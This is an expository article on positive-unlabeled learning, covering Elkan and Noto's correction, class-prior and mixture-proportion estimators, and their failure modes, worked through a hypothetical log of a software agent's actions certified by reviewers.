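# Positive-Unlabeled Learning from Verified Examples and Unlabeled Data

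## Learning when only one class is labeled

Positive-unlabeled (PU) learning is a branch of machine learning that trains a binary classifier when labels exist for only one of the two classes. A classifier is a rule that labels an item positive or negative based on its features. Ordinary training data contain verified examples of both classes, whereas PU data contain verified positives and a set of unlabeled items that nobody has checked. The unlabeled items are a mix of positives and negatives, and the data don't show which are which.

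Here a positive is an acceptable item, such as an action that a safety reviewer would approve, and a negative is an unacceptable one. A classifier can reject an acceptable item (a false rejection), which wastes time or reduces usefulness, or accept an unacceptable one (a false acceptance), which is the dangerous error.

Verified negatives are often missing because people tend to record only positives. Bekker and Davis's (2020) survey, *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data*, gives the example of medical files, which list the diseases a doctor has diagnosed but not the ones a patient doesn't have. Many people with diabetes have no diagnosis, so a blank entry is weak evidence that a patient doesn't have the disease. *PUe* (2026) makes the same point about film recommendations, where not clicking on a film doesn't mean that a user dislikes it.

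In other fields the negative class has no natural description. Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, worked with a specialized database of proteins involved in signaling across cell membranes. They observed that a biologist asked for counterexamples can only answer "all other proteins", but some of those proteins belong in the database and have not been added yet. Elkan and Noto drew 4,906 records at random from a general protein database, excluding those already in the specialized one, and manual checking showed that 348 were positives. Bekker and Davis also briefly mention adversarial settings where the negatives keep changing while the positives stay the same. In these settings, a fresh unlabeled sample is easier to get than fresh labeled negatives.

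### A log of agent actions

In a hypothetical case, a software agent (a program that carries out tasks on its own) has taken 10,000 actions, all of them logged. Of these, 6,000 are routine, and all of those are acceptable. The other 4,000 are borderline, and 3,000 of those are acceptable. Reviewers certify 1,800 actions, which happen to be a random sample of all the acceptable ones. They never record rejections, so an uncertified action may have failed review or never been reviewed.

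| Group | Acceptable | Unacceptable | Certified | Not certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine (6,000) | 6,000 | 0 | 1,200 | 4,800 |
| Borderline (4,000) | 3,000 | 1,000 | 600 | 3,400 |
| All (10,000) | 9,000 | 1,000 | 1,800 | 8,200 |

Someone who trains a classifier on this log has the last two columns and not the first two.

Let x be the features of an action (here only its group), y = 1 if the action is acceptable and 0 otherwise, and s = 1 if it carries a certificate and 0 otherwise. p(A | B) is the probability of A given B. Reviewers certify only acceptable actions, so p(s = 1 | x, y = 0) = 0. The class prior π = p(y = 1) is the share of positives in the population, here 9,000 out of 10,000, or 0.9. The label frequency c = p(s = 1 | y = 1) is the share of positives that carry a label, here 1,800 out of 9,000, or 0.2. Their product, 0.18, is the share of the whole log that carries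 a certificate, and it is the only one of the three numbers that can be found by counting.

To compare classifiers one needs a loss, a number charged for each verdict. The simplest charges 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. The risk of a classifier f is the loss it incurs on average over the population, and Niu, du Plessis and colleagues (2016), in *Theoretical Comparisons of Positive-Unlabeled Learning against Positive-Negative Learning*, split it by class:

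R(f) = π R₊(f) + (1 − π) R₋(f)

R₊ is the average loss on positives and R₋ is the average loss on negatives. A rule that accepts only routine actions rejects a third of the positives and accepts no negatives, so its risk is 0.9 × 1/3 = 0.3. A rule that accepts everything has a risk of 0.1. The second rule has the lower risk, even though it accepts all 1,000 unacceptable actions, because the simple loss weights both errors equally. If the loss weights a false acceptance five times as heavily as a false rejection, the risks become 0.3 and 0.5, and the first rule is better.

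Computing R₋ directly takes verified negatives, which the log does not have. That is the technical difficulty of PU learning in one line.

### Counting unlabeled items as negatives

The obvious shortcut is to treat every uncertified action as unacceptable and train an ordinary classifier. Bekker and Davis remark that people often do this in practice even though the assumption behind it plainly fails. The classifier then estimates the wrong quantity. It gives the probability that an action carries a certificate, p(s = 1 | x), when the user wants the probability that the action is acceptable, p(y = 1 | x). An action must be acceptable and must also be picked for certification, so

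p(s = 1 | x) = p(y = 1 | x) × p(s = 1 | x, y = 1).

When reviewers pick at random, the last factor is the same constant, c, for every kind of action. The first factor is at most 1, so no score can exceed c = 0.2, apart from estimation error. In the log, routine actions score 1,200/6,000 = 0.20 and borderline actions score 600/4,000 = 0.15. With the usual cut-off of 0.5, the classifier rejects all 10,000 actions.

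This failure is easy to miss when accuracy is measured against the certificates. The classifier that rejects everything agrees with them on 8,200 of 10,000 actions, an apparent accuracy of 82 percent, but it classifies only 1,000 actions correctly. Mansouri and Ben-David (2025), in *Learning from positive and unlabeled examples*, attribute the problem to the guarantees behind standard training methods, which hold only when labels from both classes are available.

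The scores still rank routine actions above borderline ones, as they should, and a cut-off anywhere between 0.15 and 0.20 accepts every routine action and no unacceptable one. Elkan and Noto proved that dividing each score by c gives the true probability, which is 1.0 for routine actions and 0.75 for borderline ones. All of this depends on the certified actions being picked at random from the acceptable ones. If reviewers certify some kinds of acceptable action more readily than others, scores can rise above c and even the ranking can be wrong.

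### One sample or two

PU data arise in two ways. In the one-sample setting, some of the positives in a single collection of items receive labels. The log is an example, and so are advertising data, where users click on only some of the advertisements that interest them. In the two-sample setting, someone gathers the positives separately and draws the unlabeled items from the population at large. Mansouri and Ben-David describe a company that wants to predict who will use its mobile application. The positives are its present users, and the unlabeled sample is a random set of individuals.

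The two settings leave different mixtures in the unlabeled set. Taking the certificates out of the log removes positives and no negatives, so the 8,200 actions that remain are 7,200/8,200 = 87.8 percent acceptable, a little under the 90 percent of the whole. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Accessible, Realistic, and Fair Evaluation of Positive-Unlabeled Learning Algorithms*, give the general formula for the remaining share:

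(1 − c)π / (1 − cπ)

The gap is small here because c is small. If the reviewers had certified 80 percent of the acceptable actions, only 64 percent of the remaining actions would be acceptable. In a two-sample version of the case, the company would take 1,800 approved actions from an earlier audit and leave the log whole, so 90 percent of its unlabeled set would still be acceptable. Wang and colleagues found that training methods built for one setting can lose accuracy in the other.

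The one-sample setting also provides more information. The 18 percent of the log with certificates equals π times c, so estimating either unknown gives the other. In the two-sample setting, the number of labeled positives reflects only how many someone chose to collect. Bekker and Davis advise checking which setting a method or software package assumes, since most methods can be used in both but need a conversion.

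### Other ways to train a classifier

Ordinary supervised learning uses labels from both classes, and semi-supervised learning adds unlabeled items to a few labels from each. PU learning does without the negative labels, and one might expect it always to do worse. It does not. Niu and colleagues compared upper limits on the error that arises from training on finite samples, assuming a known class prior and random draws from each class. With n₊ positives, n₋ negatives and nᵤ unlabeled items, the limit for PU learning is the lower one when

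π/√n₊ + 1/√nᵤ < (1 − π)/√n₋.

With 1,800 positives, 10,000 unlabeled actions and π = 0.9, the inequality holds only if there are ten or fewer verified negatives. If π were 0.1, it would hold for up to about 5,300. These figures come from bounds on error, not measured errors, but the difference is relevant to safety work, where acceptable items are usually the more common class. A team that can verify even a few dozen randomly drawn unacceptable actions should probably do so and use them.

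One-class classification instead trains on positives alone, typically by drawing a boundary around them. The term is not used consistently, and *One-Class Classification* (2013), a review of that field, counts learning from positive and unlabeled data as one of its branches. Unlabeled data can, however, provide evidence that positives alone cannot. Of the 1,800 certified actions, two thirds are routine and one third are borderline, which does not by itself suggest that borderline actions are any riskier. But borderline actions make up 40 percent of the full log, and their smaller share among certified actions is the evidence that some of them are unacceptable.

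Lee, Mehrotra and Zampetakis (2025), in *Smoothed Analysis of Learning from Positive Samples*, review results dating back to Natarajan in 1987. These show that almost no interesting family of classifiers can be learned from positives alone when the data can have any distribution. Even rules that split a plane along a straight line can't be learned this way. They also quote Leslie Valiant, who founded this branch of learning theory, on telling elephants from everything else: "we may prefer not discussing the distribution of the attributes of non-elephants".

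Researchers usually overcome this obstacle by using unlabeled data. Denis (1998), in *PAC Learning from Positive Statistical Queries*, showed that learning from positives requires extra information about the underlying distribution, and defined a formal model in which unlabeled examples supply it. (PAC, or "probably approximately correct", learning requires the learner's error to fall below a chosen limit with high probability.) In 2002 Liu, Lee and colleagues, in *Partially Supervised Classification of Text Documents*, addressed the practical problem of finding documents on one topic in a mixed set. They aimed to keep the known positives while accepting as few of the mixed documents as possible. Elkan and Noto then introduced the variable s to record whether an item is labeled, separately from whether it is positive.

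### Why some assumption is unavoidable

That separation exposes a problem that more data of the same kind cannot solve. An uncertified action may be unacceptable, or it may be acceptable but unreviewed. In the log, 20 percent of routine actions and 15 percent of borderline actions carry certificates. These rates would arise if reviewers picked acceptable actions at random and a quarter of the borderline actions were unacceptable. They would also arise if every borderline action were acceptable but reviewers hesitated more over them and so certified a smaller share. The log would be identical in both cases, but π would be 0.9 in the first and 1 in the second. Elkan and Noto concluded that progress is impossible without some assumption about which positives receive labels.

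Assuming that reviewers pick at random may still not be enough, because the certificates then determine only the product πc = 0.18. The true values, π = 0.9 and c = 0.2, are consistent with this, but so are π = 0.6 and c = 0.3, which would make a third of the routine actions and half of the borderline ones unacceptable. Mansouri and Ben-David showed that if the class prior is unknown and nothing further is assumed, a learner can guarantee only that its error rate is within a certain factor of the best available classifier's, and no method can improve on that factor in general. The factor is the larger of π and 1 − π divided by the smaller, which is nine for the log. The best rule there errs on 10 percent of actions, so the guarantee allows an error rate of up to 90 percent, the same as rejecting everything.

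Determining π requires knowledge about the classes themselves. If the company has independent reason to believe that all routine actions are acceptable, it can take the fraction of them with certificates, 20 percent, as c, so π = 0.18/0.2 = 0.9.

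## Correcting scores when labels are a random sample of the positives

Dividing the log's scores by the label frequency c gave the true share of acceptable actions in each group. The division is valid under an assumption that Elkan and Noto call "selected completely at random", or SCAR, and trace back to Denis. Under SCAR every positive has the same chance of carrying a label, whatever its features x:

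p(s = 1 | x, y = 1) = p(s = 1 | y = 1) = c

*PUATE* (2025), which uses PU data to estimate treatment effects, describes the labeling as a coin toss. For every acceptable action in the log, reviewers would toss the same biased coin, which lands heads one time in five, and certify the action on heads. The certified actions would therefore have the same make-up as all acceptable actions.

Statisticians have a similar assumption for gaps in data, "missing completely at random", under which whether a value is missing can't depend on the value itself. Bekker and Davis point out that in PU data, whether a label is missing does depend on its value, since every negative lacks a label and the randomness holds only among the positives.

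### Elkan and Noto's lemma

Let g(x) be the score from a classifier trained to tell labeled items from unlabeled ones, so that g(x) estimates p(s = 1 | x). Elkan and Noto proved that under SCAR

p(y = 1 | x) = p(s = 1 | x) / c.

The proof starts from the product p(s = 1 | x) = p(y = 1 | x) × p(s = 1 | x, y = 1), which holds because only positives are labeled. Under SCAR the last factor is c, and dividing both sides by c gives the lemma. In the log, this division raises the borderline score from 0.15 to 0.75.

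Dividing by c leaves the order of the scores unchanged, so anyone who needs only a ranking can skip it. *Identifying Relevant Data for a Biological Database* (Sehgal, Das and colleagues, 2008) describes a system that ranks new articles and protein records overnight for the membrane-protein database that Elkan and Noto studied. An expert then examines the top-ranked ones. Nearly everything added to the database in the preceding year had come from the automated systems. A yes-or-no decision does require c, because a cut-off of 0.5 on the true probability corresponds to a cut-off of 0.5c on g(x), or 0.1 in the log.

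### Estimating c from the scores

Someone who has only the log doesn't know c. Elkan and Noto proposed three estimators, all computed on a validation set, a batch of items kept out of training but drawn in the same way:

- the mean of g(x) over the labeled items;
- the sum of g(x) over the labeled items divided by its sum over all items;
- the maximum of g(x) over all items.

The maximum is a reasonable estimate because no exact score can exceed c. The ratio of sums is close to the mean because the scores of all items should add up to roughly the number of labels. Elkan and Noto recommended the mean. It averages over many items, so it varies far less from sample to sample than the maximum, and slightly less than the ratio, whose denominator adds some noise.

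In the log, however, the mean gives the wrong answer even though every score is exact:

(1,200 × 0.20 + 600 × 0.15) / 1,800 = 0.183

The ratio of sums also gives 0.183, and the maximum gives the correct value, 0.2. Using 0.183 instead of 0.2 raises the estimate of π from 0.90 to 0.18/0.183 = 0.98. Unacceptable actions then appear to make up about 2 percent of the log, or some 180 actions, when there are really 1,000.

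The trouble lies in one step of the argument for the mean. Elkan and Noto set p(y = 1 | x) to 1 for every labeled item, on the ground that a labeled item is certainly positive. The item is, but p(y = 1 | x) is the share of positives among all items with the same features, and a certified borderline action has the same features as 1,000 unacceptable ones. dos Reis, de Sousa and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying With Only Positive Training Data*, identified this slip and its effect: when the classes overlap, the method underestimates c and overestimates the share of positives. With exact scores and SCAR, the mean settles at

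c × (the average of p(y = 1 | x) over all positives).

For the log, that average is (6,000 × 1 + 3,000 × 0.75)/9,000 = 0.917, and 0.2 × 0.917 = 0.183. The average equals 1 only if every positive lies where there are no negatives, a condition called separability. Elkan and Noto remark that any single labeled item could in principle determine c, but in the log a routine action gives 0.20 and a borderline one gives 0.15.

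When positive means safe, this bias makes actions look safer than they are. The corrected score of a borderline action rises from 0.75 to 0.15/0.183 = 0.82. Suppose a false acceptance is four times as bad as a false rejection, so the company should accept an action only if its probability of being acceptable exceeds 0.8. With the right c, the company rejects the 4,000 borderline actions, but with the estimated c it accepts them all, including the 1,000 that are unacceptable. The one warning sign is that routine actions get a corrected score of 0.20/0.183 = 1.09, which is impossible for a probability, but software that caps scores at 1 would hide this.

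The maximum relies on a much weaker condition, that at least one region contains only positives, but it is sensitive to noise. Suppose the 6,000 routine actions fall into 60 types of 100 each, and the classifier scores each type by the fraction of its actions that carry certificates. The true rate is 0.2 for every type, but the highest-scoring type will typically score about 0.29 by chance. Using 0.29 as c gives an estimate of about 0.62 for π, so almost four in ten actions look unacceptable. This error is on the cautious side, but it would make the classifier useless for many purposes.

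One can also average over only items that are certain to be positive. *Active learning from positive and unlabeled examples* (2026) does this in a setting where the learner may ask for labels. Its algorithm discards classification rules that fit the data poorly, finds the items that all the remaining rules classify as positive, and takes the fraction of those that come back labeled. On the log, this would mean using only routine actions, which would give 1,200/6,000 = 0.2. More general estimators of π relax the conditions further.

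The bias of the mean also shows up on real data. In *Different strategies of fitting logistic regression for positive and unlabelled data*, Teisseyre, Mielniczuk and Łazęcka hid labels at random in nine standard datasets, so SCAR held by construction. The mean-score estimate of c, which lies between 0 and 1, still missed the true value by 0.04 to 0.29 on average, depending on the dataset.

### Why the scores must be calibrated

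Some of that error may come from the scores. Dividing by c makes sense only if g(x) is a probability, meaning, for example, that about 15 percent of all items with a score of 0.15 are labeled. A classifier with this property is well calibrated. Many classifiers rank items well without being well calibrated.

Suppose an overconfident classifier scores routine actions 0.26 and borderline actions 0.06. It ranks the two groups correctly, and its average score over the whole log is still 0.18, the true share of actions that are certified. But its average over the certified actions is now 0.193, so a borderline action gets a corrected score of 0.06/0.193 = 0.31 instead of the true 0.75. The usual cut-off of 0.5 would then reject 3,000 acceptable actions.

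According to Elkan and Noto, logistic regression gives well-calibrated scores, while naive Bayes, decision trees and support vector machines (SVMs, which separate two classes by the widest possible margin) usually don't. Two common fixes are Platt scaling, which fits a logistic curve from the raw scores to the observed labels, and isotonic regression, which fits a curve of any shape that never decreases. Neither requires verified negatives, because the target is s, whether an item carries a label, which is known for every item. Biologists still apply Elkan and Noto's correction to the probability output of SVMs, as in *Identification of potential riboswitch elements in Homo sapiens mRNA 5’UTR sequences*, a search for RNA segments that regulate genes.

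Teisseyre and colleagues give a reason to doubt that logistic regression is as safe as Elkan and Noto suggest. Under SCAR, the probability of a label levels off at c, but a logistic curve keeps rising toward 1. A logistic model of the labels is therefore wrong even when a logistic model of the true classes would be correct. For normally distributed features, they proved that the fitted coefficients stay in the right proportions to one another but shrink toward zero, so the model still ranks examples correctly but gives the wrong probabilities. The same objection applies to Platt scaling, but less to isotonic regression, whose curve can level off at c.

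Their remedy is to multiply the logistic curve by an unknown c and fit c and the curve jointly. On eight of the nine datasets, this estimated c more accurately than the mean score did, with an average error of 0.08 against the mean score's 0.16. On the ninth, a set of credit applications, it did much worse, with an error of 0.32 against 0.13. The method assumes that the true classes follow a logistic curve, which PU data does not guarantee.

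### Counting each unlabeled item as part positive and part negative

Instead of correcting the scores after training, one can use them to correct the training data. An unlabeled item is positive with some probability w(x), and Elkan and Noto derived it from the same quantities. Of all items with features x, a share (1 − c) × p(y = 1 | x) are positives that missed out on a label, and a share 1 − g(x) are unlabeled for whatever reason. Dividing one by the other, and replacing p(y = 1 | x) with g(x)/c, gives

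w(x) = p(y = 1 | x, s = 0) = ((1 − c) / c) × g(x) / (1 − g(x)).

For an uncertified borderline action this is 4 × 0.15/0.85 = 0.706, which is correct because 2,400 of the 3,400 such actions are acceptable. For an uncertified routine action it is 4 × 0.2/0.8 = 1.

Training then takes two rounds. The first fits g(x) and computes the weights. The second trains on each labeled item as a positive with weight 1, and on two copies of each unlabeled item, a positive with weight w(x) and a negative with weight 1 − w(x). The second round can use any learning method that accepts a separate weight for each item. Earlier researchers also weighted unlabeled items, but they treated them all as negatives with the same weight, which they found by trial and error.

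Adding up the positive weights also gives an estimate of π. In the log, they total 1,800 + 4,800 × 1 + 3,400 × 0.706 = 9,000, or 0.9 of all actions. Any error in c carries over to the weights. With c at 0.183, the total rises to about 9,820, and each uncertified routine action gets a weight of 1.11 as a positive and −0.11 as a negative.

Weighting has an advantage when the labeled items come from a separate sample. In the two-sample version of the case, the company adds 1,800 approved actions from an earlier audit to the full log of 10,000. The combined pool contains 10,800 acceptable actions, so c is 1/6, and a borderline action scores 600/4,600 = 0.130. Dividing by c gives 0.78, the correct share of borderline actions in the pool that are acceptable. The added approvals make this share higher than it is in the log. The weight formula gives the log's share, 5 × 0.130/0.870 = 0.75.

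### Tests on synthetic data and protein records

Elkan and Noto first tried the lemma on artificial data, with 500 positives and 1,000 negatives in two bell-shaped clouds on a plane. They trained one logistic regression on all the true labels and another on labels for only 20 percent of the positives, with everything else counted as negative. Using a validation set with 20 labeled items, the mean-score estimator gave c as 0.1928, against a true value of 0.2. That implies a class prior of 0.346 instead of the true 0.333. Overlap between the classes would make the estimate of c too low, as it is here, but with 20 items the error could also be chance. After the correction, the two classifiers had visibly different boundaries but agreed closely wherever both classes were dense.

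Their larger test used 2,453 records from the specialized protein database as labeled positives and the 4,906 randomly drawn records as unlabeled data. The 348 positives hidden among the latter made it possible to score the results. Elkan and Noto compared four ways of training a linear SVM:

- on the true labels of all records, as an ideal that PU learning can't reach in practice;
- on labeled against unlabeled records, with Platt scaling and division by c;
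- on the reweighted data;
- as a "biased SVM", the best earlier method, which penalizes errors on labeled items more heavily than errors on unlabeled ones and searches for the best penalties.

Elkan and Noto split the records into ten parts and tested each part with a classifier trained on the other nine. Precision is the share of accepted items that are truly positive, and recall is the share of positives that the classifier accepts. They published accuracy and F1, a single score that combines precision and recall. The approximate values below follow from those figures and the counts of 2,801 positives and 4,558 negatives.

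| Method | Precision | Recall | False acceptances | SVM trainings per split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All true labels | 95% | 94% | 130 | 1 |
| Division by c | 98% | 89% | 60 | 1 |
| Reweighting | 96% | 93% | 110 | 2 |
| Biased SVM | 95% | 90% | 130 | 621 |

Reweighting came closest overall to the ideal of training on the true labels. Division by c made the fewest false acceptances, fewer even than the ideal, but it rejected about 310 positives, compared with the ideal's 160. Its low count reflects a stricter cut-off more than a better classifier, so it is fairer to compare methods at the same number of false acceptances. If an expert tolerates 100 false acceptances, the biased SVM misses 9.6 percent of the positives and reweighting misses 7.6 percent, a difference of 55 records.

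The mean-score estimates of c were all surprisingly close to the true value of 0.876, within 0.15 percent. Even with all the true labels, the SVM misclassified 4 percent of records, so the classes overlapped somewhat in its scores. With that overlap, well-calibrated scores should have given estimates of c that were several percent too low. Calibration errors may have cancelled this bias by chance.

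The precision figures are also higher than a database curator would see in practice, because seven in eight of the positives were already in the database. If division by c found the hidden positives at the same rate as the known ones, it flagged about 310 of them along with the 60 negatives, for a precision of 84 percent on the records that still need a decision. Sehgal and colleagues report a lower precision for a different classifier on the same 4,906 records. It flagged 278, and their expert judged 192 of them (69 percent) relevant.

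Even the true labels may contain some errors. The group found the hidden positives by repeatedly checking records that a classifier had flagged, so a positive that was never flagged would count as a negative. Elkan and Noto had expected perhaps 10 percent of the unlabeled records to be positive, and the checks found 7 percent. The database also didn't include proteins at random. Sehgal and colleagues explain that a relevant protein may be missing because it closely resembles one already included, little is known about its function, or the work on it wasn't published in a well-established journal. Each of these reasons makes a relevant protein's chance of being labeled depend on its characteristics, which SCAR rules out.

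## Estimating the share of positives in unlabeled data

Elkan and Noto's recommended estimator put π at 0.98 in the log instead of 0.9, because the classes overlap. More general methods start from a different question: how much of a known distribution does a mixture contain? Statisticians call this mixture proportion estimation, and write the mixture as

F = (1 − κ)G + κH.

The goal is to estimate κ, the proportion of positives in a population. Samples are available from the population's distribution F and the positives' distribution H, but not from the negatives' distribution G. For example, a company may have some positive reviews of a product and want to know what share of all comments about it are positive (Zhu, Fjeldsted and colleagues, 2023, *Mixture Proportion Estimation Beyond Irreducibility*).

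Under SCAR, the certified actions are a random sample from H. If F describes the whole log, κ is the class prior π. If F describes only the uncertified actions, κ is the share of positives among them, which is 0.878.

### Why the data fit many answers

F and H do not determine κ if G can be anything, because one can always move some positives over to the negative side. For any δ between 0 and κ,

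F = (1 − κ + δ)G′ + (κ − δ)H, where G′ = [(1 − κ)G + δH] / (1 − κ + δ).

G′ is a valid distribution, so the smaller proportion κ − δ fits the data exactly as well as κ. In the log, setting δ = 0.3 gives the alternative described earlier, π = 0.6.

In the other direction there is a limit. A share of 0.95 would mean 9,500 acceptable actions. Two thirds of them, or 6,333, would have to be routine, but the log has only 6,000 routine actions. The largest share that fits is the maximal proportion κ*, and it equals the smallest ratio of F to H over all sets S of items that include some positives:

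κ* = min F(S) / H(S)

| Group | Share of population (F) | Share of positives (H) | F/H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 0.600 | 0.667 | 0.9 |
| Borderline | 0.400 | 0.333 | 1.2 |

The minimum ratio is 0.9, which is the true π. Elkan and Noto's maximum-score estimator of c uses the same idea, since each group's score is 0.18 divided by its ratio, so the group with the smallest ratio has the highest score.

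The minimum is needed because a multiple of H can fit F well on average and still give the wrong π. *Cost-Sensitive Unbiased Risk Estimation for Multi-Class Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2025) warns that choosing the multiple of H that best matches F overestimates π when the classes overlap. If fit is measured by the Pearson divergence, a squared-error measure, the best multiple for the log is 0.98, the same wrong estimate as the mean score gave. Du Plessis and colleagues corrected this by ruling out any multiple of H that exceeds F anywhere, which brings the estimate back to 0.9.

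So κ* is an upper limit on π. If the log's frequencies are exact and SCAR holds, the share of unacceptable actions is at least 10 percent and could be anything up to 82 percent. At 82 percent, every uncertified action would be unacceptable.

### Irreducibility and anchor sets

Treating κ* as π requires an assumption about the negatives. Zhu and colleagues substitute the mixture into the ratio and get

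κ* = π + (1 − π)γ,

where γ is the smallest ratio of G to H, or equivalently the largest share of the positive distribution that the negative distribution could contain. Blanchard, Lee and Scott proposed in 2010 to assume that γ is zero, a condition they called irreducibility. It means that p(y = 1 | x) reaches 1 for some kind of item, or at least gets as close to 1 as one likes. In the log, routine actions meet the condition because all of them are acceptable.

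Sanderson and Scott (2013), in *Class Proportion Estimation with Application to Multiclass Anomaly Rejection*, argue that many real problems satisfy it. For example, some handwritten digits are ambiguous, but every digit has some examples that nobody could mistake for another. The condition can hold even when the classes overlap everywhere. Suppose a single measurement follows a bell curve centered on 1 for positives and another of the same width centered on −1 for negatives. A negative can take any value, but negatives become vanishingly rare relative to positives as the value increases, so γ is zero.

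A stronger requirement is that an anchor set exists, meaning a region where positives occur with at least some fixed probability and negatives never occur. The routine group is an anchor set containing two thirds of the positives, but the two bell curves have no anchor set.

Under irreducibility, Blanchard, Lee and Scott's estimator is consistent, meaning that it approaches π as both samples grow. But they showed that it can do so arbitrarily slowly, because the ratio may come close to its minimum only far out in a tail, where a finite sample has almost no items. Scott (2015), in *A Rate of Convergence for Mixture Proportion Estimation*, proved a rate under a stronger assumption, which Ramaswamy, Scott and Tewari (2016), in *Mixture Proportion Estimation via Kernel Embedding of Distributions*, named the anchor set condition. Under this condition, the error shrinks like one over the square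 root of the smaller sample's size.

### When unacceptable actions look routine

Suppose 300 of the 1,000 unacceptable actions have the features of routine ones. The routine group then has 6,300 actions and the borderline group has 3,700, while the acceptable actions and their certificates are unchanged.

| Group | Share of population (F) | Share of positives (H) | F/H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 0.630 | 0.667 | 0.945 |
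| Borderline | 0.370 | 0.333 | 1.11 |

The minimum rises to 0.945, so unacceptable actions appear to make up 5.5 percent of the log when they make up 10 percent. An estimator would miss all 300 unacceptable routine actions and 150 of the 700 unacceptable borderline ones, because it scales up the number of acceptable actions in both groups.

Under SCAR, a failure of irreducibility always pushes the estimate upward, since γ cannot be negative. When positive means safe, this overstates the share of unlabeled data that is safe. Zhu and colleagues ran four existing estimators on ten test problems in which irreducibility failed, and the average estimate was too high in 37 of the 40 combinations. With biased labeling, the estimate can also be too low. In the earlier case of reviewers who hesitate over acceptable borderline actions, the minimum is 0.9 but π is 1.

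Zhu and colleagues describe practical cases where irreducibility is likely to fail. A seller who knows a customer's age and income can never be certain that the customer will buy, so the probability of a purchase stays below 1 for everyone. In radiation detection, background radiation usually covers every energy that the source of interest emits. An agent's log has the same problem if its recorded features are never enough to rule out a harmful action.

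More data of the same kind would not reveal the failure. Kanamori, Hirose and Yamamoto (2026) point out in *Identifiability and Estimation for Unlabeled Finite Mixtures under Marginal Independence* that the population and the positives together determine only κ*. Checking irreducibility would require either the true π or the distribution of the negatives, and both are unknown. The altered log is identical to one in which all 6,300 routine actions are acceptable and π really is 0.945. An anchor set is even harder to confirm, because no finite sample can show that the probability of a negative in some region is exactly zero.

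### Reading the share from the end of an ROC curve

Even when irreducibility holds, finding the smallest ratio in finite samples is difficult. Blanchard, Lee and Scott's estimator searches a very large collection of sets and adds allowances for sampling error. Scott simplified the search, but according to Ramaswamy and colleagues, its running time still grows as the number of items raised to the power of the number of features. For 1,000 items with ten features, that is 10³⁰ steps.

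Sanderson and Scott's practical version uses a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots a classifier's rate of correct alarms against its rate of false alarms as the cut-off changes. It has three steps:

1. Train a classifier to tell items in the population sample from verified positives.
2. At each cut-off, record what fraction of the positives and what fraction of the population the classifier assigns to the population.
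3. Plot the second fraction against the first, and measure the slope at the right-hand end, where both reach 1.

Near that end, the classifier assigns only the most positive-looking items to the positives. The slope is the fraction of the population that these items make up divided by the fraction of the positives that they make up, which is the ratio F(S)/H(S) again. In the log, a cut-off between the two groups assigns only borderline actions to the population. These are a third of the positives and 40 percent of all actions, so the line from (0.333, 0.4) to (1, 1) has a slope of 0.6/0.667 = 0.9.

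The end of the curve is noisy because it is based on few items, so Sanderson and Scott fit a smooth curve to the whole plot and take the slope from the fitted curve. Scott's later variant instead finds the point from which the line to (1, 1) is flattest. Both methods work if the classifier estimates probabilities perfectly, but nobody has worked out clearly how its errors affect the estimate.

Sanderson and Scott tested the method on 13 two-class datasets, with true shares from 1 to 99 percent. Its estimates of each class's share were off by 0.09 on average. The error was about 0.01 on an easy dataset with 3,738 training items and 0.27 on breast cancer records with 140.

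### Testing trial shares with kernels

Ramaswamy and colleagues avoid the classifier altogether. For a trial share κ, they subtract κH from F and rescale what is left:

(F − κH) / (1 − κ)

The result is a valid probability distribution as long as κ is no larger than κ*. A larger κ makes some probabilities negative. With κ = 0.95, for example, −67 percent of the log's unacceptable actions would be routine and 167 percent would be borderline.

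To detect this in samples with many features, the algorithm uses a kernel, a function that measures how similar two items are. Averaging the kernel over a sample gives a single point in a space of functions. The algorithm computes the distance from the trial remainder to the nearest point that a genuine distribution could produce, meaning any set of non-negative weights on the observed items. In theory this distance is zero up to κ* and then rises. In samples it is never exactly flat, so the algorithm looks for where the slope first exceeds a threshold. The two versions of the algorithm, KM1 and KM2, set that threshold by different rules.

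Ramaswamy and colleagues proved that the estimate approaches the true share when an anchor set exists and the kernel is flexible enough. A square-root rate requires a further condition on the kernel. The sample size at which their guarantee takes effect grows as 1/(1 − κ)², so it is 25 times as large at a share of 0.9 as at 0.5. This is a drawback in safety work, where most items are acceptable.

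The standard algorithm also searches only up to a share of 0.9. The log's true share happens to be 0.9, but if 99 percent of actions were acceptable, the algorithm would still return at most 90 percent. It would then overstate the unacceptable share at least tenfold, which is a cautious error but could make the result useless. A user who expects a share above 0.9 should raise the limit.

The table shows the absolute errors averaged over the six datasets in their tests, grouped by the total number of items in the two samples. AlphaMax, by Jain and colleagues, computes a likelihood for each candidate share and searches for the point where the likelihood drops sharply.

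| Method | Error with 400 items | Error with 3,200 items |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel, KM1 | 0.122 | 0.031 |
| Kernel, KM2 | 0.108 | 0.030 |
| AlphaMax | 0.121 | 0.064 |
| ROC slope | 0.163 | 0.051 |
| Elkan and Noto | 0.119 | 0.071 |

With 400 items, Elkan and Noto's method is about as good as the others, but it gains the least from more data. This is expected, because its error comes partly from overlap between the classes.

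### Best bin estimation

Kernels work less well on images and text, whose raw features are a poor measure of similarity. Most later estimators therefore reduce each item to one number, the score of a classifier that separates verified positives from unlabeled items. Lin (2018) proved in *A Flexible Procedure for Mixture Proportion Estimation in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* that two such estimators are consistent. Both come from multiple testing, where statisticians estimate what fraction of a large set of hypotheses is true.

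Garg, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Mixture Proportion Estimation and PU Learning*, proposed a particularly simple version, best bin estimation. It sets aside some positives and unlabeled items, scores them with the trained classifier, and considers the "top bin" of items that score at least t. Let qₚ(t), qᵤ(t) and qₙ(t) be the fractions of positives, unlabeled items and negatives in that bin. Then

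qᵤ(t) / qₚ(t) = κ + (1 − κ) × qₙ(t) / qₚ(t).

If the bin contains no negatives, the last term is zero and the ratio equals κ. The data do not show which bins contain no negatives, but negatives can only raise the ratio, so the method searches for a low ratio.

Taking the lowest ratio would repeat the problem with the maximum score, where chance variation in one of 60 types of routine action lowered the estimate of π to 0.62. Best bin estimation adds an allowance for sampling error to each ratio and picks the bin with the lowest total. The allowance is inversely proportional to the fraction of positives that fall in the bin. At 90 percent confidence, it is about 0.07 for the whole routine group and about 2.8 for that one type. The totals are 0.97 and 3.4, so the method chooses the whole group and returns its ratio, 0.9.

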